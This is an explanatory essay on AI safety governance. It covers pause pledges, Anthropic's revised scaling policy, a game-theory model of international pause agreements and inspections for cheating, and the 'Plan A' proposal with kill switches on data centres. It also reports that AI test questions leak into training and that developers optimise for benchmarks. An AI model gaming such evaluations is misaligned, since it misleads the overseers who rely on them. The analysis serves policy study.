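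The French companies really were small, but a company can also distort a measurement without changing what it measures. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and turn their pollution controls fully on. US regulators said in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. AI test results can be distorted without any intent to cheat. Sarma and colleagues report that test questions often leak into training data, and that leading tests often become too easy within two years of release, partly because developers optimise for them.

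Finally, people can skew the forecast itself to influence a decision. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2005), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, found that forecasts for nine out of ten rail projects had overestimated passenger numbers, by an average of 106 percent. Honest optimism may explain part of this, but forecasts had not become more accurate over 30 years, which is easier to explain if high forecasts help to win funding. High cost forecasts can also block a policy. Before the US limited sulphur emissions in 1990, industry estimated the cost at more than $1,000 a ton, yet permits sold for less than $200 for most of the decade. Cheaper low-sulphur coal accounts for much of the difference, so this case doesn't prove that anyone exaggerated.

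### Promises that stop being worth keeping

A trigger affects behaviour only if people expect someone to act on it. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott illustrated this in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) with houses on a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences. But once enough people have built houses, defences cost less than repeated floods, so the government will pay for them. Builders foresee this, so they ignore the announcement.

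A promise to pause AI development can fail in a similar way. Suppose a pause costs a company $10 billion and prevents $30 billion of expected harm if competitors pause too, but only $4 billion if they carry on. A company that expects competitors to match its promise has good reason to make it. If they carry on instead, keeping the promise costs more than the harm it prevents, even for a company that cares as much about the harm as about its own money.

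#### Anthropic's pause pledge

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy that "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The company removed this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason resembles the $10 billion example. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it adds that this has not happened yet. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also says that governments had acted slowly, that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone, and that the thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed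 most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and stronger models exist by the time such trials end.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes another problem in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down alone, a great sacrifice with little benefit to the public. He writes that this put enormous pressure on staff to find that models lacked the capabilities in question, though he doesn't think they made any unreasonable decisions. Karnofsky wanted the policy changed, so he has a reason to stress the pressure, but it is also awkward for an adviser to the company to admit. If he is right, a severe automatic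 response can make an indicator less reliable when it matters most.

The new policy keeps a narrower promise about models that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams. Anthropic will delay development if necessary while it has a significant lead, or if every competitor with such a model can show strong safeguards that Anthropic cannot yet match. This promise is easier to keep because it no longer requires the company to stop while less careful competitors overtake it. However, Anthropic itself judges whether these conditions hold.

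In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. In a second post on the policy, he argues that nothing in the new version binds the company, so everything depends on trust. Anthropic can change the policy easily, and had revised it three more times by 26 May, according to its list of versions. Chris Painter of METR, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, liked the emphasis on public risk reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows in small steps and no single step sets off an alarm.

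Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old pledge was weaker than it looked, because an escape clause let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They still see a loss. An actual pause would have been a costly and therefore believable signal of danger, and a report that admits high risk while defending a release won't have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own pledges. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, and they had always thought a pause unlikely.

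Nine months later, Anthropic nevertheless delayed its next training run and stopped the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). No published trigger required this pause, so Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. A short delay may therefore harm a developer less than the argument against unilateral pauses suggests, but one day's share price is weak evidence about the effects of a year-long pause.

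### Rival countries and the agreement clock

Countries face the same problem as companies, but they have no government above them to enforce a promise. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds a second country to his model of AI development. This follower is six months behind the leader and advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion provides 81 percent of the follower's progress at first but fades as the gap closes, so if the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, not six.

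A leader that pauses alone has only those 12 months. Rules that only slow the leader down can increase the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, the probability of a catastrophe somewhere in the world is 80 percent if both countries race. If only the leader adopts the monthly risk limit, its own risk falls, but the overall probability rises to 97 percent because the follower catches up while both have very dangerous systems. Minimum shares for safety research and customers, which spread the delay over the whole period, lower the probability to 41 percent. That figure assumes that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other, and it is 86 percent otherwise.

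Both countries can pause longer if they do it together and neither cheats. But computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so the later a country breaks the agreement, the faster it catches up, even though the visible gap between them has not changed. Gan calls this effect the agreement's clock.

Each country in the example values cooperation at 2.5, a race at 1.0 and undetected cheating at 3.2. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both race again. A 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating, because the expected value of cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as cooperating. The less time there is to discover cheating, the more intensive the inspections must be. Cooperation is worth only 1.5 more to each country than a race, so at Gan's assumed cost neither will pay for inspections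 that would find cheating in less than 18 months on average.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Average time to discovery needed for deterrence | Worth paying for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | No |

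Cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. If inspections cost twice as much, the agreement never starts. If they cost half as much, cooperation remains worthwhile until at least month 31.8. The model no longer applies by then, because the planned 36-month pause would end and the leader would restart before the follower could catch up. If restarting after a discovery takes two months, cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

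Deterrence in this sense gives weak protection, since a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting that rate to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times the amount either country would pay for.

The threat to restart must also be credible. Gan's game uses milder risks than his own scenario. With the scenario's 80 percent risk from racing, the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to cheating, so no amount of inspection would deter cheating. About six months of safety research would make a race less deadly and the threat credible, but the agreement would then last only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement to start unless inspections became cheaper.

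Gan invented all the values and inspection costs, so the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. He also treats a temporary lead as decisive, even though in his scenario a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader and the leader still finishes first after restarting on schedule. The direction of the change is more dependable, because in every version where a country has any time to respond, that time shrinks as computing power grows.

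#### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed proposal for such an agreement. It presents "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the US and China prevent a race that would have produced superintelligence in 2030, delaying its arrival until 2040. According to Gan's summary, they reach their agreement in 2029 and pause development at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) adds that the plan would spread power across more companies and countries.

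Plan A's five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example, but the comparison is loose because Plan A pauses at a much higher level of capability and includes measures that Gan's example leaves out. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country would hold switches that could destroy the other's new computing power if the deal broke down, or the two would build data centres in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without killing anyone. A country that cheated would then lose much of the computing power that drives its AI progress. The plan's supporters estimate that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that verification would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new one.

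The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10 percent chance that a secret project in this scenario would stay hidden and advance fast enough to win. One reader objected that China might gain from signing and cheating even if the secret project failed, because the agreement would still slow the US. The agreement would also slow China's declared projects, but a government that cared mainly about America's lead might accept that.

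### Designing for the response

A government can discourage rushing by applying a restriction from the day of the announcement, so that training runs started afterwards count towards the limit. But companies then have no chance to point out mistakes before the rule affects them, and those that had already signed contracts in good faith lose money.

Spreading duties across several thresholds reduces a developer's incentive to stay just below any one of them. If crossing a single threshold costs a developer $10 million, it will spend up to $10 million to avoid crossing it. If the same duties are split into ten equal steps, it will spend only up to $1 million to avoid each one. A gradual response also makes accurate public forecasts possible again. But officials then have to measure and defend ten thresholds, and the early steps may offer little protection.

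Outside testers have less reason than the developer to find a model safe. Sarma and colleagues recommend secret test questions and tests that change every month, which are harder to train for. Such tests cost more than a fixed public test, and the public can't check a result that depends on secret questions. Outside testers also need close access to models that developers want to protect from theft. A milder automatic step, such as extra monitoring instead of a full stop, would ease the pressure Karnofsky describes but give less protection if the danger is real.

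Companies can make their promises conditional on one another, as Anthropic now does, but each may then wait for the others to go first. An offer with a date, such as "we will stop on 1 March if our two largest competitors do", gives those competitors something definite to accept or refuse. A law is more credible than these promises because the company can't cancel it, but a badly chosen threshold is then harder to correct. Plan A's switches are the most drastic option, and a false alarm or a hacker could trigger them and destroy billions of dollars' worth of equipment.

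Agreements between countries need stricter terms as the response time shrinks. One year to detect cheating is enough at the start of Gan's example, but by month 12 the follower needs only 8.6 months to catch up. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and inspectors verify it, cooperation becomes safer and lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. In this model, freezing the growth of computing power would keep the response time from shrinking. Customers would lose all the services that the extra capacity could have provided, which is a large loss because computing power would otherwise grow sixteenfold over a two-year pause.
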